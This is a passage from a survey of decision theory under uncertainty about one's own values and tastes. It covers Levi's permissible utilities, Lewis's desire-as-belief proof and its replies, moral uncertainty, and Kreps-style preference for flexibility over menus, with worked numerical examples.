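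This disagreement cannot arise if utilities are measured by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, because the method assigns numbers so that a gamble's utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The rules can give different answers if the numbers measure something else, such as how much the shopper would enjoy each outcome, and she dislikes risking that enjoyment. This possibility arises more naturally on the deliberative reading.

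### When values are unsettled

So far, we have assumed that one of the candidate functions is the agent's own. But Katherine may value both the closeness of a small family and the bustle of a large one without ever having settled how to weigh them. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that an agent always has a single ranking of her values. In *Choice and Foreknowledge* (1986), a chapter of his book *Hard Choices*, he proposes that an agent's commitments leave her with a set of permissible ways to evaluate her options. An option is admissible if it ranks best under at least one of them, and a rational agent chooses only among admissible options. If she is also unsure of the facts, she may also have a set of permissible probability functions. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* states the resulting test, which an option passes if it maximises expected utility for some permissible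 pair of a probability function and a utility function.

If only Katherine's two original functions are permissible, A and B are both admissible. Fostering a child (C), which is worth 6 under the first function and 3 under the second, is not, because it is not best under either. But *Isaac Levi memorial for IJAR special issue* notes that Levi used convex sets of utilities, so any weighted average of two permissible functions is also permissible. With weight w on the first function and 1 − w on the second, A is worth 10w, B is worth 4 − 4w and C is worth 3 + 3w. Fostering is best when w is between 1/7 and 3/7, so it is admissible too.

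Convexity removes the problem of scale. If Katherine multiplies the second function by 3, the weights that produce each ranking change, but the set of possible rankings stays the same, so the same options pass. However, the test may rule out very little. It also does not use her credences of 0.4 and 0.6, since the functions in Levi's set are not rival hypotheses about what she wants. Leaving out the credences is appropriate if her values are unsettled. But if there is a fact about what she wants, and she is 99 per cent sure that she wants a second child, it would be strange to treat A as just as acceptable unless she thinks the stakes are very unequal.

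In 2025, Horton and Ross published a rule that permits any option that is best under some permissible preferences. The rule can handle both unknown and unsettled values. They argue that it is less demanding than its rivals and leaves room for acts that go beyond what morality requires.

Here is one way to apply the view to Katherine. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 that her preferences leave A and B unranked, 0.28 that she prefers A by 10, and 0.42 that she prefers B by 4. Leaving the unranked case aside, A leads by 0.28 × 10 − 0.42 × 4 = 1.12. Suppose she may fill the gap in the unranked case with a preference for either option, up to a certain strength. If the limit is 3, a preference for B can reduce A's lead by at most 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so only A is permissible. If the limit is 10, it can reduce the lead by up to 3, which is enough to put B ahead, so B is permissible too.

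This calculation still uses a common scale. Horton (2023), in *Practical Reason and Permissible Preference*, says the view avoids the problem of comparing value between theories. It could do so by treating different ways of setting the scale as equally permissible. But if Katherine may set the scale however she likes, both A and B are permissible whenever she has some credence in each preference. To get more guidance, she has to exclude some scales, which again requires a way to compare the two preferences.

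### Gambles between options that one cannot compare

Incomplete preferences can also lead to puzzling verdicts about gambles. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines a woman called Mira who loves marbles and matchsticks and values each extra one as much as the last. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. She is not indifferent either, because she would still have no preference if the first trade offered a fifth matchstick.

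Suppose someone offers her a coin toss that leads to the first trade on heads and the second on tails. On average, the toss gives her one extra marble and one extra matchstick, which she would gladly accept if they were certain. But she does not prefer either possible result to what she has, so it is hard to see why she should prefer the toss.

Lederman derives a preference for the toss from independence and the assumption that Mira is neutral about risk when only one of the two goods is at stake:

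1. Rolling a four-sided die that makes her win four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, win four marbles or lose four marbles is as good for her as keeping what she has.
2. The roll becomes better if she gets four marbles whenever she loses four matchsticks, and four matchsticks whenever she loses four marbles.
3. Two of the four results now give her four marbles, at a cost of either four matchsticks or none. Together they are as good as getting four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two results are likewise as good as getting four matchsticks for two marbles.
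4. The improved roll is therefore as good as the coin toss, and she must prefer the toss to what she has.

Levi's test gives the same result, because the toss is better than what Mira has under every weighting of marbles against matchsticks. Lederman thinks preferring the toss would be baseless for someone who does not care about coin tosses as such. One reply is that making both trades would leave Mira with two more of each, so under any weighting at least one of the trades must be an improvement. This would be a good reason to take the toss if she had a true weighting and did not know it, but it is less clearly a reason if she has none. Lederman also explores giving up independence, and considers whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete, but has doubts about each response.

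Someone who cannot compare her options might also end up worse off through a series of choices that each seem permissible. For example, if she cannot compare a diving holiday with a safari, she might swap the first for the second, and then swap the safari for the same diving holiday at a worse hotel. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a series of choices. In this example, she can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up.

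### How forced choices can look like errors

An observer may mistake unsettled values for irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a machine that learns a person's utility function from her choices and tries to do what she wants. They imagine a fully rational person with two utility functions who must always pick one option, even when the functions conflict. She resolves each conflict by taking a weighted average of the two, with weights that vary slightly from one occasion to the next.

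With Katherine's two functions, A ranks higher if the weight on the first is above 2/7, or about 0.29. If she aims for a weight of 0.3 but it varies by a few hundredths, she will sometimes choose A and sometimes B. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when the variation is small, such choices look approximately like those of someone with one utility function who makes random errors. The apparent errors are larger where the two functions favor different options.

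In Benavoli and colleagues' model, this matters when the machine decides whether to act on its own estimate of a person's utility function or leave the decision to her. If it treats that estimate as certain and takes her to be prone to error, it never leaves the decision to her. Letting her answer that she cannot compare two options stops her from appearing to make errors she has not made. They therefore criticise the usual way of collecting human preferences to train AI systems, in which people have to pick one of two answers.

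The proof assumes that the person weighs her values again for each choice. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of making forced choices can have the same effect, but some would not. For example, the students who priced wine after seeing an arbitrary number seemed to stick to their first answers. Someone who chose this way would look perfectly rational, and the machine would attribute to her a complete ranking that she does not have.

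## Whether a desire can equal a belief about value

If Katherine averages over her possible utility functions, her credences determine how much she favours each option. When she becomes more confident that she wants a second child, having one rises in her ranking, even if nothing else about her changes. Her desire for a second child then looks like a kind of belief about how much the child would be worth to her.

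Many philosophers deny that desire and belief can be so closely connected. They follow David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that neither requires the other, even in a perfectly rational person. David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) defends Hume's view by trying to refute one alternative, the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If Lewis's argument also worked against averaging, Katherine could not rationally use that method.

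Lewis meant objective goodness, but his proof does not depend on what "good" means. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that the word could just as well mean "would satisfy my desires", which is the meaning that matters for Katherine. They also stress that the thesis is about what rationality requires. It is plainly false as a description of ordinary people, since someone can think a run would be good and not want to go.

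### Lewis's proof

The proof uses Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an agent has a desirability, V, for each proposition as well as a credence, P. Let B be the proposition that Katherine has a second child. Its desirability is the average over the different ways it could be true:

V(B) = Σ_i P(S_i | B) × V(B and S_i)

Here P(S_i | B) is her credence that the world is in state S_i, supposing that B is true. If desirabilities run from 0 to 1, as credences do, the thesis Lewis attacks is:

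V(B) = P(B is good)

Lewis later called his original proof "needlessly complicated" and published a shorter one in 1996. It has six steps:

1. According to the thesis, V(B) = P(B is good).
2. The thesis must still hold after Katherine learns that B is true. Her new desirability for B will then be P(B is good | B).
3. Learning that B is true does not change how desirable B is. (This assumption is called Invariance.)
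4. Therefore P(B is good | B) = P(B is good). In other words, whether B is good must be independent of whether B is true.
5. Now suppose that she learns only "B, or B is good". This excludes no possibility in which B is true, so P(B is good | B) stays the same. But P(B is good) rises, because all the possibilities it excludes are ones in which B is not good.
6. The two credences are now different, so the thesis and Invariance can no longer both hold.

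For example, Katherine might start with a credence of 0.5 that she will have a second child and, independently, a credence of 0.6 that it would be good. A friend who knows her well then tells her that if she does not have another child, she will be missing something good. If she trusts the friend, she rules out the last possibility in this table and raises the others in proportion:

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
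|---|---|---|
| B, and B is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B, and B is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Not B, and B is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Not B, and B is not good | 0.2 | 0 |

Her credence that a second child would be good is now 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, but her credence in this on the supposition that she has the child is still 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. According to the thesis, the child's desirability is now 0.75 and will fall to 0.6 when she learns that she is going to have it, which contradicts Invariance.

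The proof fails only in trivial cases, such as when Katherine is already certain whether a second child would be good. Requiring only that desire and credence be nearly equal does not help, because the gap between the two credences in step 4 can be large, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) observe in *Desire Beyond Belief*. Bradley and List (2009) use different evidence in *Desire-as-belief revisited* that makes this clear. If Katherine had learned that B and "B is good" are not both true, her credence that B is good would have been 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Supposing that she had the child, it would have been 0.

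### Whether desire survives getting what one wants

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance because, on the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Suppose Katherine is certain that a second child is worth 4 to her and her present family is worth 0. If her credence that she will have the child is 0.5, she expects a value of 2, so news of the child would be 2 better than she expected. If her credence is 0.9, she expects 3.6, and the same news would be only 0.4 better. Once she is certain she will have the child, it is no longer news, and its desirability is 0. Stefánsson and Bradley find a similar idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

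This is a good objection to combining Invariance with that interpretation, but it depends on where one sets the zero point of the desirability scale. In the example, having the child is always 4 better than not having it, and that difference is what matters to Katherine's decision. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, distinguishes two ways to measure how desirable B is on the supposition that A is true. His own relative measure is V(A and B) − V(A), which leaves out the desirability of A itself. James Joyce prefers an absolute measure, which includes it. If Katherine supposes B itself, B has a desirability of 0 on the relative measure, but on an absolute measure it is as desirable as before. Someone who measures desires absolutely can therefore accept Invariance, and then Lewis's proof works.

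Causal decision theory gives another way to reject Invariance. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but argue that his opponent may escape it by adopting a causal theory. After the friend's remark, Katherine's credence that a second child would be good is 0.75. Having the child would be evidence that lowers this credence to 0.6, but it would not *cause* the child to be less good. On a causal theory, she can therefore put the desirability of having the child at 0.75, as the thesis requires, and lower it to 0.6 if she learns that she will have the child.

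### Keeping values apart from facts

Bradley and List show that the thesis and Invariance can both hold if an agent treats facts and values as independent. They describe each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the credences in the two to get the credence in the world. Learning a fact then never changes any credence about what is good, so step 4 still holds. The friend's remark is about both what will happen and what would be good, so hearing it does not count as learning a fact in this sense.

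The drawback is that Katherine could not learn from factual evidence what would be good for her. If "good" means "would satisfy my desires", facts such as her envy of a pregnant acquaintance and the way she lingers over her son's old clothes should affect her credence, but in Bradley and List's model they cannot. Bradley and List accept that facts and values may be correlated, but they think Invariance is then implausible. In their example, someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump hopes that high jumping counts for more in judging athletes. If she learns that she will do well in the 100 metres after all, she may hope for the opposite.

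Hájek and Pettit question the proof's unstated assumption that "B is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. On some theories of ethics it does not. If "B is good" means "I approve of B", the proposition it expresses depends on the speaker's attitudes, which may change when she gets new evidence. After the friend's remark, the sentence might express a different proposition, and Katherine's credence in that proposition might still match her desire.

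Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. However desirable Katherine finds B, she probably has a matching credence in some proposition, but nothing makes that proposition the claim that B is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that some serious theories do make the content of a claim about value depend on the agent. For example, some philosophers hold that the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness by her own credences, so what "right" means for her changes as those credences change. A familiar objection is that two people who disagree about what is good would then merely be reporting different attitudes. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitudes still suggests that someone has made a mistake.

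Even if that is a good defence of a theory of ethics, it doesn't help Katherine. She is collecting evidence about whether she wants a second child, and the evidence can bear on that question only if the question doesn't change in the meantime.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof depends on an assumption that can be shown false from principles Lewis accepted. But even if one of these replies succeeds, the thesis still leaves no room for some good things to be better than others.

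Stefánsson and Bradley imagine sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard and will drown without help. They are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and they would find saving both friends about twice as desirable as saving one. The thesis cannot allow this, because a credence close to 1 cannot double. If their credence is 0.9 that saving Ann would be good and 0.95 that saving both would be, the thesis implies that saving both is only about 5 per cent more desirable. For saving six friends to be six times as desirable as saving one, their credence that saving any particular friend would be good could be at most one sixth. The example does not use Invariance and works equally well against a causal version of the thesis.

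### Desire as expected goodness

John Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires something as much as she expects it to be good. If G_i is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then:

V(B) = Σ_i i × P(G_i | B)

To apply this to the table, suppose that a world in which Katherine has the child is good to degree 1 if B is good and degree 0 if it is not. The desirability of B is then 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6. It stays at 0.6 after the friend's remark, and would stay there if she learned that B was true, because her credence in each degree of goodness supposing B does not change. Lewis's proof does not affect this result, because it relies on a difference between her credence that B is good and her credence that B is good supposing B, and Broome uses only the second.

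The formula also works for Ann and Bob, since the world can be good to a higher degree if both survive. It follows directly from Jeffrey's formula by sorting the possible worlds by goodness, as long as each world's desirability equals its goodness.

Stefánsson and Bradley see a difficulty if desirability measures how welcome news would be. The desirability of B should then fall to 0 when Katherine learns that B is true, but the expectation on the right-hand side of Broome's formula does not change. Their solution, similar to Hájek and Pettit's, is to let the worlds that count as good to a given degree change with her attitudes. The difficulty does not arise if she measures goodness from a fixed zero, as she does when she compares her options.

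Ittay Nissan-Rozen raised a more serious challenge in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015), proving that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. The thesis is still consistent on its own, since it follows from Jeffrey's formula once worlds have degrees of goodness, but anyone who accepts it has to give up one of the other conditions. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), London and Mohseni extend Jeffrey's framework to agents who are unsure of their own values, and prove that under broad conditions such agents can expect to gain by pausing to refine them.

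Broome thinks his formula is as acceptable to followers of Hume as to their opponents. Humeans can say that a world's goodness ultimately depends on people's desires, which their opponents deny. On the Humean view, Katherine's leaning towards a second child may follow from her beliefs, but those beliefs are about what she wants, much as someone might want an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry.

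### Valuing something on the supposition that it has a certain value

Broome's formula assigns a desirability of i to a world that is good to degree i. Lewis made a similar assumption in defending Invariance. He considered the possibility that pain is the only good thing and that everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. He was almost certain that pain is not good, but he thought he had to value this possibility highly because it included the claim that pain is good.

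In *Is Value Under Hypothesis Value?* (2018), Nissan-Rozen asks whether a rational agent who supposes that the value of an option is x should always value it at x. He argues that this principle is trivially true in some contexts, but not in debates about moral uncertainty or about choices that change the person who makes them. His earlier paper *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) presents a counterexample to a rule that relies on the principle, namely that a morally motivated agent should maximise expected moral value.

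The assumption could fail for a person's own desires. Suppose a patient like Moran's has a therapist who suspects that he wants revenge on a colleague. The patient has a credence of 0.3 that he wants revenge with a strength of 10, and a credence of 0.7 that he does not want it at all. Letting the matter drop is worth 2 to him in either case. If he averages the possible strengths of his desire, revenge scores 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should take it. But he sees nothing good about revenge. Even if he has the desire, he might value satisfying it at only 1, because he regards the desire as something to get over. Revenge then scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so he should let the matter drop.

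A defender of averaging can reply that 10 was not the patient's utility for revenge. If utility measures how much he values something overall, then a utility of 10 for revenge means that he values revenge at 10. This makes the assumption true by definition, but it also makes utilities harder to discover. Katherine's envy and daydreams are evidence that she strongly desires a child, but they are weaker evidence of how much weight she would give that desire if she were sure of it.

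### Desires under a moral supposition

Makins draws a similar distinction for moral theories. He imagines a lottery winner who wants to give the money away but is torn between two moral theories. On an impartial theory, in which the winner has a credence of 0.4, giving to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving to close relatives is worth 10. On a theory that favours family, the charity is worth 40 and the relatives 60. The expected moral values are:

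Charity: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424

Relatives: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

The charity would still rank higher if the winner's credence in the impartial theory were only 3 per cent. Makins calls this effect "swamping", because a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false can determine her choice by assigning very large values.

He proposes that the winner should instead average the desires she would have under each theory. She might care about her family even if impartial morality required her to treat everyone alike. Suppose she would desire giving to charity at 60 and giving to relatives at 45 under the impartial theory, and at 20 and 70 under the other. The averages are then 36 for the charity and 60 for the relatives, so she should give the money to her relatives.

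This method also works for moral theories that assign no numbers. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend the truth about his terrible singing may have some credence in an absolute ban on lying. The ban includes no measure of how bad a lie would be, but she can suppose it is correct and consider how much she would then want to be honest.

One objection is that it excuses a selfish person too easily, since she could give morality almost no weight under any theory. Makins accepts that she may deserve moral criticism, but denies that she is choosing irrationally given what she cares about. Another objection is that a sincere moral judgement might always override a person's other motives. In that case, supposing a theory true would commit the person to its priorities, and swamping would return. Makins thinks that anyone who holds this view of moral judgement has little reason to object to swamping.

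The method requires the winner to compare her desires under different suppositions. In a 2017 book, Richard Bradley likened a supposition to a standpoint and objected to comparing how things look from two standpoints at once. Makins replies that people compare beliefs across suppositions without difficulty. For example, they can ask whether rain in London, supposing it rains in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, supposing a positive test. In 2022, Bradley clarified that he accepts such comparisons but does not think they can be the basis for assigning numbers to desires.

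The choice between a relative and an absolute measure does not matter here, as long as the winner's credence in each theory does not depend on what she chooses. The relative measure subtracts the desirability of the theory being true, which is the same for both options. If she would be sorry to learn that impartial morality was correct, that lowers the desirability of giving to the charity and of giving to her relatives by the same amount.

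### What this means for averaging over one's own utilities

Lewis's proof and the example of Ann and Bob refute, at most, the claim that the strength of a desire equals a single credence. Katherine's averaging does not depend on that claim. Like Broome's formula, it takes an expectation over different degrees of value.

Lewis's proof does matter for averaging if Katherine's choice is evidence of what she wants, and the friend's remark shows how easily it can become evidence. Suppose a second child is worth 1 to her if she wants one and 0 if she does not, and her present family is worth 0.7 either way. She should have the child on a causal version of the rule, which uses her credence of 0.75, but not on an evidential version, which uses 0.6.

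Nissan-Rozen's two results threaten averaging more. His triviality result matters if Katherine's desires have to satisfy his other three conditions as well as Broome's formula. His question about value under a hypothesis matters whenever the candidate utility functions describe something other than how she now values her options overall, such as the strength of a craving or the tastes she would have after the child was born. She then has to decide how much each of those utilities should count for her now before she can average them.

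## Detecting uncertainty about taste in choices between menus

If Katherine averages over her possible utility functions, she makes the same one-off choices as someone who is certain of the average, so an observer cannot tell from them that she is unsure. Economists look for such uncertainty in earlier choices between menus, which are sets of options from which an agent will pick one later. Someone who doesn't know whether she will feel like steak or salad next Friday may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only one of them. If she knew she would want steak, adding salad to the menu would not make it more valuable to her.

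Suppose Katherine can settle the question of a second child now or wait a year, by which time she expects to know what she wants. Committing herself to her present family leaves her with the menu {A}, committing herself to a second child leaves {B}, and waiting leaves {A, B}. As before, she has a credence of 0.4 that A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 0, and a credence of 0.6 that A is worth 0 and B is worth 4. The menus {A} and {B} are worth the familiar averages, 4 and 2.4. To value a larger menu, she takes the best option on it under each utility function and averages the results:

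V({A, B}) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4

Someone certain that A was worth 4 and B was worth 2.4 would value {A, B} at only 4, because she would know she was going to pick A. She would accept no loss from waiting, whereas Katherine would accept any loss below 2.4.

This works only if Katherine expects to learn her taste before she has to choose. If she expected to be just as unsure in a year, she would pick A for its higher average, and {A, B} would be worth 4 to her as well.

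### Kreps's theorem

An observer sees how a person ranks menus, but not her credences or utilities. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps asked which rankings could come from someone who is uncertain about her future tastes. He required the ranking to be complete and transitive and added two conditions. Here M ≽ N means she likes menu M at least as much as menu N, M ~ N means she is indifferent between them, and M ∪ N is the menu of everything on either.

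1. A larger menu is never worse: if N ⊆ M, then M ≽ N.
2. If adding N to M makes no difference, it still makes no difference after M has grown: if M ~ M ∪ N, then M ∪ L ~ M ∪ N ∪ L for every menu L.

To see why the second condition is reasonable, suppose that soup adds nothing to a menu of steak and salad. Then, however the diner feels on the night, steak or salad will suit her at least as well as soup. That remains true if the restaurant adds fish to the menu.

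Kreps proved that if the number of options is finite, any ranking that meets these conditions has the following representation:

V(M) = Σ_s max_{b in M} U(b, s)

Each s is a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is the utility of option b under that taste. The formula takes the utility of the best option on the menu under each taste and adds these utilities. It contains no probabilities because the probability of each taste can be multiplied into the utilities under that taste. In Katherine's case, A could have a utility of 4 under the first taste and B a utility of 2.4 under the second.

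The tastes are built from the person's ranking of menus. For each menu, one collects all the options that would add nothing to it, including those already on it. Each collection defines a taste under which options in the collection are equally bad and all others are equally good. Adding an option to a menu then raises the best available utility under at least one of these tastes exactly when the person thinks the option improves the menu. Finally, one adjusts the sizes of the utilities until the sums rank all the menus as the person does.

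The evidence that a person is uncertain about her tastes is that her choices meet Kreps's conditions and she strictly prefers some combined menu, such as {A, B}, to each of its parts. A hidden-state representation of her choices is weak evidence on its own, because *Closure operators* (2022) proves that every complete and transitive ranking of menus has a more general representation of this kind, which needs at most 14 states for three dishes.

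### Which tastes the agent expects

Kreps's theorem does not determine what the possible tastes are. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with someone who always prefers the longer menu. Suppose she is choosing between restaurants that serve some or all of three dishes. Either of these sets of tastes would explain her ranking:

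| | Set 1: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 | Set 2: taste 1 | taste 2 | taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the first set, a menu of one dish is worth 4, a menu of two is worth 5, and a menu of all three is worth 6. With the second set, the values are 3, 5 and 6. The menus rank in the same order, although the two sets have no taste in common. The diner is indifferent between two of the dishes under every taste in the first set, but under none in the second.

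Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a restaurant offers two options, salad and a coin toss between steak and fish, and then adds a third, a coin toss between salad and steak. If the diner has the first set of tastes, the new option never beats the others, and the menu is worth 5 with or without it. If she has the second set, the new option is worth 1.5 under taste 2, where the others are each worth 1, so the value of the menu rises from 4.5 to 5. An observer can therefore tell which set to rule out from how she ranks the two menus.

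The method works in general if each possible future taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. Apart from some technical requirements, Dekel and colleagues need only assume that letting the agent toss coins between the options on a menu makes the menu neither better nor worse for her. This assumption is mild because a toss between two options cannot have a higher expected utility than the better of them.

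They call the resulting set of tastes "essentially unique". Every representation of this kind contains the same possible rankings of lotteries, but one can still relabel the tastes or change the scale of the utilities under any of them. (If there are infinitely many tastes, the sets may also differ in some that the others approach as a limit.)

The proof starts from two representations of the same agent's ranking of menus, one of which includes a taste that the other lacks. Each taste in either representation gets an upper limit on utility, and the menu contains all lotteries that stay within every limit. If the limits are well chosen, removing the one for the extra taste makes the menu larger but raises the best available utility only under that taste. The representation without the extra taste therefore implies that the agent is indifferent between the two menus. Since both representations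 describe the same ranking, the extra taste never affects it and should not have been included.

This result makes it possible to compare people. If one person cares about an added option whenever another does, the first person's set of tastes includes all of the second's.

### Why the probabilities remain hidden

Lotteries reveal which tastes Katherine thinks possible but not how likely she thinks they are. If an observer doubles the probability of a taste and halves its utilities, their product is unchanged. To keep the probabilities adding up to 1, he also has to lower the probability of another taste and raise its utilities to compensate. For example, Katherine could have a credence of 0.8 that A is worth 5 and B is worth 0, and a credence of 0.2 that A is worth 0 and B is worth 12:

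V({A, B}) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 6.4

{A} would still be worth 4 and {B} 2.4, and the value of every menu of lotteries between A and B would also stay the same. But Katherine thinks she will probably want a second child under the original numbers, and probably won't under the new ones. An observer who saw only her choices between menus could not tell which set of numbers was right. Katherine may have some sense of how strong each desire would be when she compares her own utility functions, but the observer has no access to that.

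Dekel and colleagues suggest looking for something the agent values equally under all her tastes. A diner may not know what she will feel like eating but know exactly how much she will mind spending an extra $10. Her willingness to pay then puts all her tastes on one scale. This is again a shared reference point, and it has the same weakness in Katherine's case.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses outside information instead. His example is a retailer who signs a contract with a supplier before she knows how high demand will be. The contract can make the quantities she may order depend on a published measure of consumer confidence, which is evidence about demand.

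The same method would work for a diner whose tastes depend on the weather. Suppose hot and cold evenings are equally likely, and the restaurant offers two surprise dishes. The first is steak 60 per cent of the time and otherwise salad, and the second is salad 60 per cent of the time and otherwise steak. She will pick the first if she feels like steak and the second if she feels like salad. An economist then finds that she is indifferent between the changes in each of these pairs:

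- raising the first dish's chance of steak by 10 percentage points on cold evenings, or by 20 points on hot evenings
- raising the second dish's chance of salad by 30 points on cold evenings, or by 10 points on hot evenings

More steak in the first dish helps her only on evenings when she feels like steak. Since she needs twice the increase on hot evenings to be equally happy, she must think she is twice as likely to feel like steak when it is cold. By the same reasoning, she must think she is three times as likely to feel like salad when it is hot. The only probabilities of feeling like steak that fit both ratios are 0.8 on cold evenings and 0.4 on hot ones. How much she likes steak doesn't matter, because it affects both sides equally.

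The weather must be informative about what she will want. Otherwise, both ratios would be 1 and any probability would fit. Sadowski proves that the method identifies the probabilities only if the possible tastes do not outnumber the outside conditions that shift her beliefs in independent ways. The economist must also know how likely each kind of weather is, or find out from further choices.

A more serious limitation is that the method assumes the weather changes how likely she is to want steak, but not how much she enjoys it when she does. If steak is more satisfying on a cold evening, the economist will mistake part of her enjoyment for a higher probability of wanting it. Sadowski shows that the economist cannot detect this error from choices between menus, because any ranking that fits a model in which both the probabilities and her enjoyment change also fits one in which only the probabilities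 do.

### When fewer options are better

Kreps's first condition rules out people who would sometimes rather not have a choice, and Dekel and colleagues drop it. In the version of their theory that adds up utilities, some tastes count negatively, so the agent values a menu less the more it offers to someone with one of those tastes.

One of their examples involves snacks. Suppose someone values a menu at 10 if it includes an apple, and expects cravings for chocolate and crisps that she would rather not have to resist. Each craving takes away 3 if the snack is available. The apple alone is worth 10, the apple with either chocolate or crisps is worth 7, and all three together are worth 4. An earlier theory of temptation by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer could not describe her preferences, because it required a combined menu to rank between the two menus that make it up, and she ranks the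 menu with all three below both of the menus worth 7.

Because the set of tastes is essentially unique, choices between menus of lotteries also show which tastes make the agent want flexibility and which make her want commitment. Ulysses would prefer a menu without "stay with the sirens". Katherine might prefer to keep the option of a second child on her menu but remove another option that she expects to find tempting.

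### Comparing menus with later choices

A diner who pays extra for a restaurant with salad and then orders steak every time seems to have been wrong about her tastes. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, propose a test that uses both her choice of menu and what she later picks from it. It has two conditions:

1. If adding an option makes a menu strictly better for her, she sometimes chooses that option from the enlarged menu.
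2. If she sometimes chooses an added option, and not just to break a tie, then adding it makes the menu strictly better for her.

The diner who always orders steak fails the first condition. Someone who sees no value in having salad on the menu but sometimes orders it fails the second. This suggests that she did not foresee one of her own tastes. To rule out ties, the economist checks whether she would still sometimes choose salad if it and the rest of the menu were slightly different.

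If both conditions hold, a single set of tastes explains her choice of menu and her later choices. The probabilities are then unique too, because the model sets them equal to how often she makes each choice. If someone like Katherine chose A from {A, B} 40 per cent of the time, the economist would conclude that A was worth 10 to her when she wanted it, not 5.

However, the test checks only whether she foresees each taste, not whether she judges its probability correctly. Suppose she expected to want A 80 per cent of the time, with a utility of 5, but then wanted it only 40 per cent of the time. She would pass, and the economist would wrongly infer a utility of 10. The method also needs repeated choices from the same menu, which Katherine will never make.

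Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested the theory on 239 people paid through the website Mechanical Turk to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A "Low" contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, a "High" contract paid 40 cents for 50, and a "Flex" contract let people do either. After working under each contract, participants chose between them for a final session. Small side payments showed whether they would give up money to get the contract they wanted.

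Dean and McNeill excluded almost half of the participants for careless answers. Of the remaining 124, 35 per cent were willing to pay for Flex over both Low and High. This share was 48 per cent when the researchers also varied the number of sums in the low target. Only 6 per cent preferred fewer options. The targets people had worked towards in the earlier sessions fitted the theory fairly well. Among people who were not indifferent, 96 per cent of those who had used the low target strictly preferred Flex to High, and 83 per cent of those who had used the high target strictly preferred Flex to Low.

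These figures are good evidence that people pay for options they use. They are weaker evidence about any one person's tastes, because each participant worked under each contract only once before choosing, and the researchers had to pool the choices of similar participants to estimate frequencies. Participants may also have been unsure whether they could finish in time, rather than how they would feel about the effort. Dean and McNeill think this is unlikely, since few people came close to the time limit and those who did were somewhat less likely to want flexibility.

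In a further experiment, the high target was either 30 or 70 sums, and the computer drew the number after people had chosen a contract. More people then wanted flexibility. This suggests that uncertainty causes people to value larger menus, but the added uncertainty was about the contract, not about taste.

### Other explanations of the same choices

Uncertainty about the facts can make people want to keep their options open even when they know their tastes perfectly. Someone who loves picnics in the sun and museums in the rain will pay to postpone her choice until she has seen the forecast. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) explains preference for flexibility this way, as a sign that a person expects information the observer can't see. Adding data on later choices doesn't necessarily show whether she is uncertain about her tastes or about the facts.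 *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) combines data on choices between menus with data on later choices, as Ahn and Sarver do, in a model of an agent who learns privately about the facts.

Nor does wanting flexibility show that a person has credences about her tastes. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that any ranking that meets Kreps's first condition also fits an extreme pessimist. She looks at the best option on the menu under each taste and values the menu by the lowest of these utilities:

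V(M) = min_s max_{b in M} U(b, s)

A pessimist who judges each menu by its worst case could value all three of Katherine's menus exactly as she does, without assigning any probabilities. Suppose the pessimist considers one taste under which A is worth 4 and B is worth 6.4, and another under which A is worth 6.4 and B is worth 2.4. At worst, {A} is worth 4 and {B} is worth 2.4. {A, B} is worth 6.4 under either taste.

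Menus of lotteries can help to tell the two women apart. Averaging satisfies a version of the independence condition for menus, which says that mixing two menus with the same third menu does not change which is better. If each possible taste obeys expected utility, pessimism of this kind generally violates that condition. But if the menus contain only sure things, the two women may make the same choices.

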